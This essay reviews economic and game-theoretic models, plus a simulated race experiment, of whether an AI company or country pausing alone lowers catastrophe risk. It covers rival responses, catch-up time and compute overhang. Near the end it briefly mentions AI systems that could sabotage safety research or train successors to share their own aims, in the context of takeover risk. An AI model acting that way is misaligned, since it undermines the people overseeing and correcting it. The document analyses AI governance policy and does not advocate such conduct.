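A company that pauses alone can also use up its lead too soon. Scott Alexander made the most discussed recent case for this argument in *Against SURA* (2026). SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", his name for the view that careful companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do. He would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If that proves impossible, he wants the companies that take alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) most seriously to stay ahead until superintelligence is close. They would then pause together for as long as their lead allowed, use their very advanced models for alignment research, and release a superintelligence just before the next company could. On this view, a company that stopped today would waste time it will need later.

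A lab with a lead can sometimes reduce risk more by pausing later than by pausing now. Suppose its lead is three months, and each month of pausing reduces risk by 0.2 percentage points now but will reduce it by 1 point when superintelligence is near. Using the lead to pause now would reduce risk by about 0.6 points, while using it later would reduce risk by about 3. But waiting works only if the lab still has a lead by then and really does stop. If the chance of both is less than one in five, the lab would do better to pause now.

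There are reasons to doubt both. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead left to use. Alexander himself accepts some risk that the careful companies will fail to agree on a pause, in a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). By the time they tried to agree, a company that had spent years refusing to stop because of its rivals would face the same rivals and have more to lose.

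Even so, some of Alexander's critics think the fallback deserves attention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed that a global pause will probably not happen and that many of the futures that go well will involve something like the fallback. He thought extreme forms of stopping alone could damage it but expected reasonable forms to help on balance, though he was unsure whether the effect was positive or negative.

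### From "could backfire" to "will not promise"

Anthropic's argument shows at most that a lone pause could make the world less safe, and a policy has to cover the cases in which it would not. Suppose a pause by the safest lab has two possible outcomes. If rivals do not react, ecosystem risk falls from 9.7 to 7.85 per cent. If the third lab's risk rises to 8 per cent, the total rises to 10.8 per cent. The pause raises expected risk only if the second outcome has a probability above about 63 per cent. At even odds, always pausing would give an average total of 9.3 per cent, slightly below the 9.7 per cent from never pausing.

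A rule with an exception could do better than either. If the lab paused only when its rivals would not react, the average risk would be about 8.8 per cent. The possibility that a pause might backfire is therefore a reason to add an exception for those cases. Anthropic's old policy had such an exception, which let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. To justify dropping the whole rule, Anthropic needed to show that an exception could not work or that the rule did harm for another reason.

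Karnofsky accepted that a lone pause might be right in some future circumstances, but had very little confidence that he could specify them in advance. Those circumstances would depend on the political climate, what evidence of danger the company could show, and who would find it convincing. Competitors' safeguards and unreleased models are hard to observe from outside. A badly drafted promise to pause could oblige the company to make a very large sacrifice that nobody thought was good for the world.

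He had considered keeping the old rule until Anthropic needed the exception, and did not think this would have been clearly wrong. But staff would have had to work from two conflicting plans, one listing the safeguards that would make the risk low and the other listing those the company could realistically build. He also feared that using the exception at the last moment would teach other companies that they could abandon a promise as soon as it became inconvenient without alarming anyone.

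Some readers objected to his defence. One replied that if the promise had always depended on competitors, the policy could have said so directly, and that Anthropic employees had described it to him as binding. Another thought it valuable to have at least one company that must show its models are safe before it proceeds, because otherwise proceeding without such proof becomes normal across the industry. A third objected to treating the political climate as fixed, arguing that frontier developers help create it and that Anthropic could have said publicly that a pause was possible and desirable.

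Williams and Freund sided with Karnofsky, with reservations. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred dropping it. They warned that a company relying on the exception would have an incentive to argue that it was adding little to the total risk, even when it was adding a lot. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. But they also saw a drawback to giving up the promise, since a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have spurred others to act.

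Exceptions are hard to specify, but that is a better argument against a detailed promise than against any promise. Anthropic could always revise its policy to handle unforeseen cases, although by Karnofsky's account the revision took about a year of hard work. It could also have promised a short, fixed pause while it looked for evidence about its rivals, which would not have required predicting the political climate.

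His complaint about distorted testing is harder to answer with an exception, because staff would still know that an unwelcome result could halt the company's work. But this problem has little to do with rivals making a lone pause backfire, since a law requiring every developer to stop at the same threshold would give each of them the same reason to find that its models fell below it. The obvious remedy is to have someone outside the company judge the tests. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress under the new policy.

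Others have proposed pauses that include a condition for resuming. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a frontier developer that stops training stronger models, moves the staff to alignment research and products, and resumes if others do not follow its example. If it resumes before losing its lead, a less careful rival does not take its place, and it keeps its income and safety research during the pause. Lifland favours a similar approach on a larger scale, in which development pauses first to signal seriousness to China and resumes only if a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown fails.

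A company could instead offer to pause only once its rivals had agreed to do the same, which looks safer, but Irving doubts that this commitment is easier to obtain. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, while a conditional pause requires it to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond. Irving argues that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

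## Whether rivals slow down or speed up when one developer pauses

The argument against pausing alone assumes that rivals would not slow down enough to make the pause worthwhile. A pause gives rivals reasons both to slow down and to speed up. A rival that is now more likely to come first has more to lose from a catastrophe and less need to cut corners. But a rival that had thought it couldn't win may speed up because it now has a chance. Economists have tried to work out which effect is larger by modeling equal or nearly equal competitors, and two researchers have run a simulated race with human participants.

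### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

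Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same safety level. If one team lowers its level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The extra danger, also ε, matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the two effects balance:

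s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (en).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* and *e* are both 1, it is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three and 80 per cent with five. Adding a team makes each team less likely to be the one whose precautions matter, though it doesn't change how much a rival gains by cutting corners.

Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. If every team knows every other team's capability, the risk with the same values rises to 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five, because the leading team takes risks whenever the next one is close. More teams mean more danger except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, the risk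 falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

No team pauses in this model, but two changes to it resemble a pause. In the first, one of three teams drops out, each of the others raises its safety level from a third to a half, and the risk falls from 67 to 50 per cent. In the second, one of two teams stays in the race but takes every precaution. With *µ* and *e* at 1, the other team's best reply is to raise its own safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the risk falls from 50 per cent to about 12. The other team already expects to win, so cutting more corners would mostly endanger its own victory.

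This result depends on a disaster being as bad for the winner as for everyone else. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every firm's payoff in a disaster is zero. The teams also choose only once, so no team can catch up while another waits.

A pause might also free resources for rivals, such as investors' money or scarce chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives depends on the number of firms. Above a critical number, firms race even though each expects that succeeding would leave it worse off.

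### What makes a lab accept a month of delay

Gan models how the race unfolds over time. Each lab divides its computing power between research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a lab spends 50 per cent of its computing power on research on stronger models and 5 per cent on safety research. The race then takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe.

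Delay is valuable in the model because safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the full-speed rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. But slowing down requires a large cut in research, because every lab's compute doubles every six months and a slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more compute. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays the finish only from 18 months to about 22.

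Each lab tries to maximize a payoff with three parts multiplied together:

payoff = chance that no lab causes a catastrophe × discount for finishing late × (B + Πp).

Here *B* is what a lab is worth if the world survives but the lab does not win, Π is the extra value of winning commercial leadership, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level.

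The lab then has to decide whether one more month of delay is worth it. Let *V* be the amount by which total cumulative hazard would fall if every lab took another month. If there are *N* equally dangerous labs and only one of them delays, the hazard falls by *V*/*N*. In return, the lab loses *r*, the monthly discount rate, plus κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* from its lower chance of winning, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. It accepts the delay if

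V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side of the second inequality the hurdle. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month and a prize worth half of the industry's total value, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month, made up of 0.75 per cent plus 7.5 per cent from the fear of losing the prize.

A common rule has a much lower hurdle. If every lab delays together, the full *V* counts and nobody loses ground, so another month is worthwhile as long as *V* is at least 0.25 per cent. The rule that is best for the labs' combined payoff cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent of compute, which is close to a halt. The race then takes 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6 per cent. (The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is not a common rule in this sense because it does not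 limit speed.)

### One lab stops and two continue

Gan next holds one of the three labs at a lower research share and calculates how the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Catastrophe risk | Risk if all three adopt the restrained lab's share | Lone restraint's share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
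| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Rivals slow down when one lab almost stops, but only from 50 to 35 per cent. Most of the reduction in risk comes from the restrained lab itself. If the other two had stayed at 50 per cent, the risk would still have fallen from 75 per cent to about 61, so their response accounts for only about 4 points of the 18-point fall. On these numbers, rivals would respond weakly, as the defenders of carrying on argue, but the pause would still be worthwhile as a way to reduce risk.

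The response is weak because the two remaining labs still race each other. Gan also calculates that if coming first brought no reward, labs would put only 0.33 per cent of compute into capability research and the risk would be 12 per cent, even though each lab would still ignore two-thirds of the benefit of its own delay. If labs counted the whole benefit but still competed for the prize, they would put in 3.1 per cent and the risk would be 33 per cent.

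In some conditions rivals speed up. For a small slowdown by one of several level labs, the others slow down too if

Π/B > N(N − 2),

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows. With three labs the prize must be worth more than 3 times *B*, with four labs more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times. Gan's own example has a ratio of exactly 3, so its rivals don't react to a very small slowdown at all.

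The condition comes from two opposing effects. When a competitor drops back, a remaining lab's chance of winning might rise from one in three to one in two. It then gains more from an extra month's lead, which is a reason to hurry. But it also expects to own more if the world survives, which is a reason to take care, and a larger prize strengthens that reason.

Rivals are less likely to speed up when a lab stops almost completely than when it slows down a little. If one of three labs drops out, the same calculation puts the boundary at a prize equal to *B*, so the other two slow down if winning would more than double a lab's value. With a prize that small and the model's other inputs unchanged, the race would be much slower to begin with. Labs would put about 8 per cent of compute into capability research, with a risk of 49 per cent. The remaining two labs therefore speed up only if they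 were already going fairly slowly.

### What the model leaves out

Gan describes the numbers as an illustration. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. Assuming a full-speed risk of 25 per cent instead lowers the racing hurdle from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent a month, and a common rule would then cut the risk to 3.8 per cent. Gan doesn't repeat the table for this case, but if rivals kept their pace, one lab's near-total stop would lower the risk from 25 to about 18.5 per cent. Gan's method of choosing κ also fails if the race at full speed takes less than about 13 months, because no value then makes a 50 per cent research share a stable choice for all three labs.

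Another simplification bears more directly on pausing. Gan fixes safety effort at 5 per cent of compute, so a rival can't take advantage of a pause by moving staff and chips from safety to capabilities, though it might want to. When Gan makes every lab devote 25 per cent to safety, the labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent.

Each lab in the model also picks one research share for the whole race, so it can't pause and resume or react to who is ahead. The labs are equally careful, and each builds up its own safety knowledge. The model therefore doesn't test two other arguments against pausing, that the labs taking over would be more reckless and that everyone would lose the paused lab's safety research.

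### A rival that also fears disaster

In Gan's model, every lab's research adds to the danger, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, assume that the danger depends only on the most capable firm. At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast to increase its capability, from zero to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while both firms are below the threshold. If either is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. A firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β.

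Three situations are possible, depending on how large the hazard is. (Since the hazard can grow as the frontier moves away from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
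| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

A firm that races instead of keeping to the threshold gains 1 − *g* in capability per unit of time. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), so both prefer to race together if the hazard is below that amount. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, but will still slow down if the hazard is above that amount. Between these two values, each firm wants to pace if the other will and to race if it won't, as in an assurance game.

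A worked example in the paper falls in that middle range. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold, and the follower is a little behind. The leader slows to the threshold's speed, and the follower races until it catches up. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing all along. If the follower slows too, the leader's payoff comes to about 0.370. The possible gain is nearly five times the possible loss, so with these numbers the leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17 per cent chance that the follower will too.

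Above the upper boundary, the leader gains from slowing briefly even if it knows its rival will never slow, because a short safe period is worth more than the part of its lead it loses.

A rival's self-interest also gives a pausing firm some protection. If the two are level at the threshold and one stops, the other can go ahead. But a disaster would end its profits too, so it has a reason to wait for safety to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh apply this reasoning repeatedly to prove a minimum payoff for each firm, and use it to derive a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date. The proof assumes that safety advances at more than half the maximum development speed and that firms are not too patient.

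Whether real companies would behave this way depends on what they believe about the hazard. Both firms in the model know the hazard and agree on it. A real company that thinks the danger is slight will behave as if it were in the racing-only range, whatever the actual danger, and may see a competitor's pause as an opportunity, as Karnofsky expected some of Anthropic's rivals to do. The model's firms also care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that racing would be harder to sustain if firms cared about the harm to society as well.

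If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, safety would take so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing despite the risk of disaster. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but a race remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### Hidden models

Companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by adding a fixed lag before a new model affects profits and danger and becomes visible to the rival. A firm that has promised to pace can then race secretly during the lag. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the first firm has a lasting lead.

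Pacing fails at low hazard and holds at high hazard, regardless of the lag. At intermediate hazard, it holds only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest firms could benefit from showing their internal progress to outsiders, such as METR staff working inside a company.

This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams learn how close the race is before making a single choice, and a close race tempts them to take risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, so each can punish the other for speeding up. This ongoing information is more useful for a pause that depends on rivals joining in.

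### When fear of disaster slows nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared catastrophe does not restrain rivals at all. Two players are deciding whether to deploy AGI. The one that deploys pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and the player wins a prize *V*; otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the player that holds back gets nothing from a safe system but suffers the same disaster from an unsafe one. So deploying is better than holding back if

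πV − (1 − π)D − I > −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is on both sides and cancels, leaving π*V* > *I*, so the severity of the disaster does not affect the choice.

The algebra is right, but it assumes that if one player holds back, the other will deploy just as soon and with the same chance of disaster, so waiting protects nobody. In the other models, one developer's restraint reduces the total danger, at least for a while, so the potential harm from a disaster still affects its decision. Tan's conclusion therefore applies better to the last moments before a deployment that someone is certain to make than to the months of research before it.

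Tan also considers a player that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. This player gains an extra benefit from deploying first, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between its estimates of how likely each system is to be safe. If it thinks its own system is 90 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 80 per cent, the extra benefit is a tenth of *D*. The worse the disaster would be, the stronger this player's incentive to deploy first.

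A developer that pauses may persuade its rivals that AI is more dangerous than they had thought, which could make them speed up instead of slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard makes pacing more likely. In Tan's model, learning that a disaster would be worse does not change the pace of equally careful rivals, but it speeds up those that think they are safer.

### How much a player must fear losing control

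Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for a state to pause, both when its rival pauses and when its rival races. In their model, a state that pauses takes every precaution and slows down but can still win, while a state that races and wins runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They measure the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

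The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race in which both states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. The percentage in brackets is the leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice.

| | Pauses if the rival pauses, when the cost is above | Pauses even if the rival races, when the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two level states (50%) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
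| Leader with a small lead (73%) | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Laggard behind a small lead | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| Leader with a large lead (95%) | any cost | any cost |
| Laggard behind a large lead | 3.9 | 17.8 |

When two states are evenly matched and the cost is between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if the other did, but not while the other raced. If one visibly paused first, the other would have reason to follow. Below 1.6, each races even if the other pauses. A large lead makes it easy for the leader to pause but makes the laggard harder to persuade to pause. These thresholds fall quickly if the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible. With twice as much uncertainty, an evenly matched state pauses against a racing rival at a cost of about 2.2 instead of 8.9.

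A pause by one state always lowers the risk in this model. If two evenly matched states both race, the risk is 15 per cent. If only one races, the careful state still wins about 18 per cent of the time, so the risk falls to about 12 per cent. But the model can't show a pause provoking a racing rival to go faster or become more reckless, because it gives a state that is already racing no way to do either.

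### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave when they can see a competitor taking risks. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round of the game described earlier, a safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each further round it had a 20 per cent chance of ending. The player who finished ahead won a prize, but could lose everything in a setback that became more likely with each unsafe choice. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

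The researchers had predicted that players would choose safety more often at 90 per cent than at 60, but found almost no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Players in both groups behaved more safely than those in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, but the differences were modest, at about a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* of 0.34 and 0.32).

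The other player's last choice mattered more. If it was unsafe, the odds of a player choosing unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. This suggests that visible restraint might encourage some restraint in return. However, the players' choices were all shaped by their shared history, so the figures don't prove that one choice caused the next.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them correspondingly. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. All the findings about opponents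 and positions came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

If falling behind does make players take more risks, the effect would apply first to the developer that pauses. Its rivals would be ahead and would have just seen a safe choice, and players in the experiment tended to play more safely in both situations. The greater danger in such a race might therefore be that the careful player stops being careful. But the experiment can't show how people respond to a shared danger, because only the risk-taker could suffer a setback. It also can't show whether competition itself made people less safe, because every pair competed under the same rules.

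### When the reaction could outweigh the pause

Equally matched rivals have limited ability to offset one lab's pause by speeding up. In Gan's example, the two rivals' combined hazard would have to rise by almost half to cancel the benefit of one lab's near-total stop. Even if both devoted 95 per cent of their compute to research, the most the model allows, their hazard would rise by only about a fifth. The risk of catastrophe would be about 68 per cent, still below the original 75 per cent. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's pause cannot make the frontier advance faster if the follower is already racing at full speed.

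Whether a pause raises or lowers total risk therefore depends mainly on assumptions these models hold fixed. One is that the labs are equally dangerous. If the pausing lab had contributed less than about 18 per cent of the total hazard in Gan's example, instead of a third, its rivals could in principle cancel the benefit by raising their research share to the maximum. Another is that rivals respond only by changing their speed. They could do more harm by moving people and computing power away from safety, or by using money and chips that would have gone to the paused lab.

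How much a pause helps depends mostly on the size of the prize and how much danger rivals see. If rivals expect a large prize but also fear losing it in a catastrophe, they may slow down a little. If they think the danger is small, they will probably carry on as before, and the pause will remove only the danger from the paused developer. When only the most capable model is dangerous, even that benefit ends once a rival catches up. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), assumes this would take about 12 months.

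## How long a leader can pause before it backfires

A leading developer can pause for a while before anyone overtakes it. How long depends partly on diffusion, the progress a follower makes by copying or learning from the leader. A follower can train its models on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation) and use algorithms that the leader has published or failed to protect. Once the leader pauses, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy.

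*Agreements Have a Clock* models this with two countries. The leading country's companies all slow down together, while the trailing country keeps developing at full speed. The results therefore apply to a pause by a whole national industry, such as that of the US, and need adjusting for a company that stops alone. The race has the same start and finish as in Gan's model of equal labs, and again takes 18 months at full speed.

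### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Suppose the follower gains a fixed amount *a* each month from its own research, and diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap that remains. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀, the follower draws level after

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

Here *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt, and *T** is the catch-up time. If the follower had been keeping pace, its lag in months was *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*, which is close to 1 when the follower copies almost nothing and rises as it copies more.

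For example, if capability is measured in months of the leader's normal progress, a follower six months behind has to gain one unit a month to keep pace. If *u* is 3.9, about 0.8 of that unit comes from diffusion and 0.2 from the follower's own research, and δ is 0.133. The catch-up time is then ln(4.9)/0.133, or about 12 months.

| Months since the leader halted | Gap | Follower's monthly gain from diffusion | From its own research |
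|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower covers most of the distance in the first six months and then slows to a fifth of its original speed.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimated in August 2026 that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China and that China would take about a year to catch up if US companies halted. Gan did not directly measure how much of the follower's progress comes from copying, but calculated a share of about 80 per cent by assuming this catch-up time and a six-month lag. The share would be 94 per cent with a four-month lag and 58 per cent with an eight-month lag.

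In Gan's full model, where computing power grows and AI speeds up its own development, a follower that copies less catches up sooner. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, and a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. If diffusion supplies 41 per cent and the lag is the same, catching up takes 7.6 months. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing takes only 4.4 months. This is shorter than its lag because it covers the same ground later, with more computing power than the leader had.

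### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in the example above is a fifth of the leader's normal speed. This works because the follower has almost nothing to copy when the two are nearly level. But the lead still shrinks. At half speed, it falls towards about 2.2 months of progress, and if the leader later halted, the follower would draw level in only about seven months.

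In Gan's full model, the leader must devote about 0.86 per cent of its computing power to capability research to be sure of staying ahead. At 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. At 0.06 per cent, the near-halt that was best for equal labs, the leader would lose its place after about 13.6 months if a foreign follower were racing.

A leader can raise total risk by slowing down too much, even if it keeps its lead. If it holds research at 0.85 per cent and spends the usual amount on safety, it finishes just before the follower draws level, but the race takes 47 months. Total risk is then 72 per cent, and 59 points of that come from the follower, which has spent years building dangerous models with less safety knowledge. At 2.5 per cent, the research share Gan selects, total risk is 57 per cent, and slowing down further raises it.

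### Four rules for a leading country

The AI Futures Project set out four ways for the US government to slow its companies down:

- The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies could instead have to spend at least 70 per cent on customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, which would leave 5 per cent for capability research.
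- They could do AI research only with the help of models trained at least nine months earlier.
- Outside assessors could estimate each company's risk, and the government could cap it at, for instance, 1 per cent a month.

Gan tested a version of each. The table also includes a pause that shifts the computing power from capability research to safety research. Its middle columns are based on the assumption that the race ends when either country reaches the final milestone, and that the winner then removes the danger from the other country too.

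| What the leader does | Total risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Part that comes from the follower | Total risk if both countries run to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and serves customers | 71% | 18 points | 96% |
| Limits research to 5% and raises safety to 25% | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
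| Uses older models for research | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| Slows down to keep monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |

The two pauses differ so much because the leader learns more about safety in one than in the other. In the model, a year with research compute moved to safety cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost 90%. A year spent serving customers still cuts it by about 40%, because half of ordinary safety learning needs no compute of its own. So the customer-serving pause, which would be the simplest to enforce, is a poor one in this model.

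Without a follower, using older models would lower the leader's risk from 75 per cent to 68 per cent, and capping monthly risk would lower it to 65 per cent. With a follower, both measures raise the total risk because they slow the leader mainly near the end of the race. Three-quarters of the danger at full speed lies in the second half of the capability range, which a racing leader crosses in about three months. If the leader spends longer there, the follower almost catches up and also spends longer there, with safety knowledge that has grown only half as fast. The follower never takes the lead in either case.

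A pause at the start avoids this problem, partly because the model assumes the follower is harmless until it reaches the milestone where the race begins. If the leader pauses there for 12 months, the follower arrives just as the pause ends.

This ranking matters because Amodei has now proposed a rule about older models, which would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. The delay grows as AI becomes more capable, which is the pattern that does harm in Gan's model. However, the AI Futures Project expects the rule to postpone the point at which AI systems could sabotage safety research or train their successors to share their own aims, a benefit that Gan's model leaves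 out.

### The case for slowing down late

In August, the AI Futures Project thought a well-run cap on risk would be the best of its four options, the opposite of Gan's ranking. A constant limit on research compute causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak. The group wanted the delay to come later, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with alignment and governance. Scott Alexander's plan to save the lead until superintelligence is close depends on the same idea.

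This argument has little effect on Gan's numbers, because Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of capability. If advanced models made safety research several times as productive, a late slowdown would look better. The best time to pause also depends on the length of the race. When Gan doubles the race to 36 months, the leader does best to pause after almost 15 months instead of immediately. Total risk then falls from 87 per cent to 49 per cent.

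The AI Futures Project would also adjust its cap in response to China, loosening it if China accelerated. Gan's ceiling stays fixed while the follower catches up, so an adjustable cap should do less damage. But the group conceded that time at lower capability levels might be worth more if companies could not protect their models from theft and distillation, since competitors would then have less to take. By December its researchers preferred to limit research compute for the time being, as Lifland explained when disagreeing with Amodei.

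### If the follower finishes too

The fall from 80 to 29 per cent depends heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other. Gan suggests that it might do so through some defensive intervention, but the model doesn't cover what this would be or whether it would work. If it didn't work, the follower would carry on to the final milestone with its own poorer safety methods, and a 12-month pause by the leader would lower total risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. The result of a 24-month pause agreed by both countries depends on the same assumption, with total risk at 7 per cent if it holds and 79 per cent if it doesn't.

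The follower's knowledge of safety then matters much more than how long the leader waits. The next table assumes both countries run to completion.

| What the leader does | Follower learns half as fast about safety | Follower learns as fast as the leader normally does | Follower learns half as fast but adopts half of the leader's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
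| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Limits research to 7.7% and raises safety to 25% | 90% | 51% | 35% |

Sharing safety findings achieves little in a full-speed race, because there are few findings and little time to use them. Sharing them during a pause halves the total risk. A leader that stops and publishes its safety research could do far more good than one that only stops. But much safety research also advances capabilities, as the AI Futures Project points out, so publishing it might help the follower catch up.

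These results are not independent evidence that pausing works, because Gan built that benefit into the model. The AI Futures Project had guessed that good regulation could lower the risk of an AI takeover from 75 per cent to about 40, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would have the same effect. The model is more informative about how a follower changes the value of a pause and which kinds of restraint a follower can undo.

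### The compute overhang

Opponents of pausing often raise the "compute overhang" objection, which is that chips accumulate during a pause. When the pause ends, developers can train models with much more computing power than before, and capability may jump faster than researchers can test the results and correct mistakes. The strongest version of this objection is that a pause replaces a series of small, manageable increases in capability with a single large and dangerous one.

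Gan's model includes part of this effect. In the model, computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone uses it for research. By the model's equations, a leader that pauses for a year at the start then finishes the race in about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays the end by only about five months. After a three-year pause, the whole race would take about three and a half months.

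Total risk still falls to 29 per cent with the one-year pause, because the extra safety knowledge outweighs the faster finish. But the model counts the danger of training stronger AI systems per unit of capability gained, not per month, so a rapid climb is more dangerous than a slow one only because it leaves less time to learn. The result therefore doesn't fully answer the objection, because people who worry about an overhang usually think that sudden jumps are dangerous in themselves.

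A better reply is that a shorter pause creates a smaller overhang. If the amount of computing that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in ten years but by only about a third in one year. The AI Futures Project considers unused computing power a more serious problem for long international agreements than for a pause by one country. Most of the growth in Gan's example would have to come from buying more chips, and a developer that had stopped training stronger models might buy fewer. Gan notes that the model does not include this possibility.

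Another reply is that developers could resume gradually, for example by slowly raising the share of compute used for capability research. This is easier for a leader with a long lead. If a rival is about to catch up, the leader will be under pressure to resume at full speed, with all the chips it has accumulated. A pause that lasts nearly as long as a rival needs to catch up therefore makes the overhang worse.

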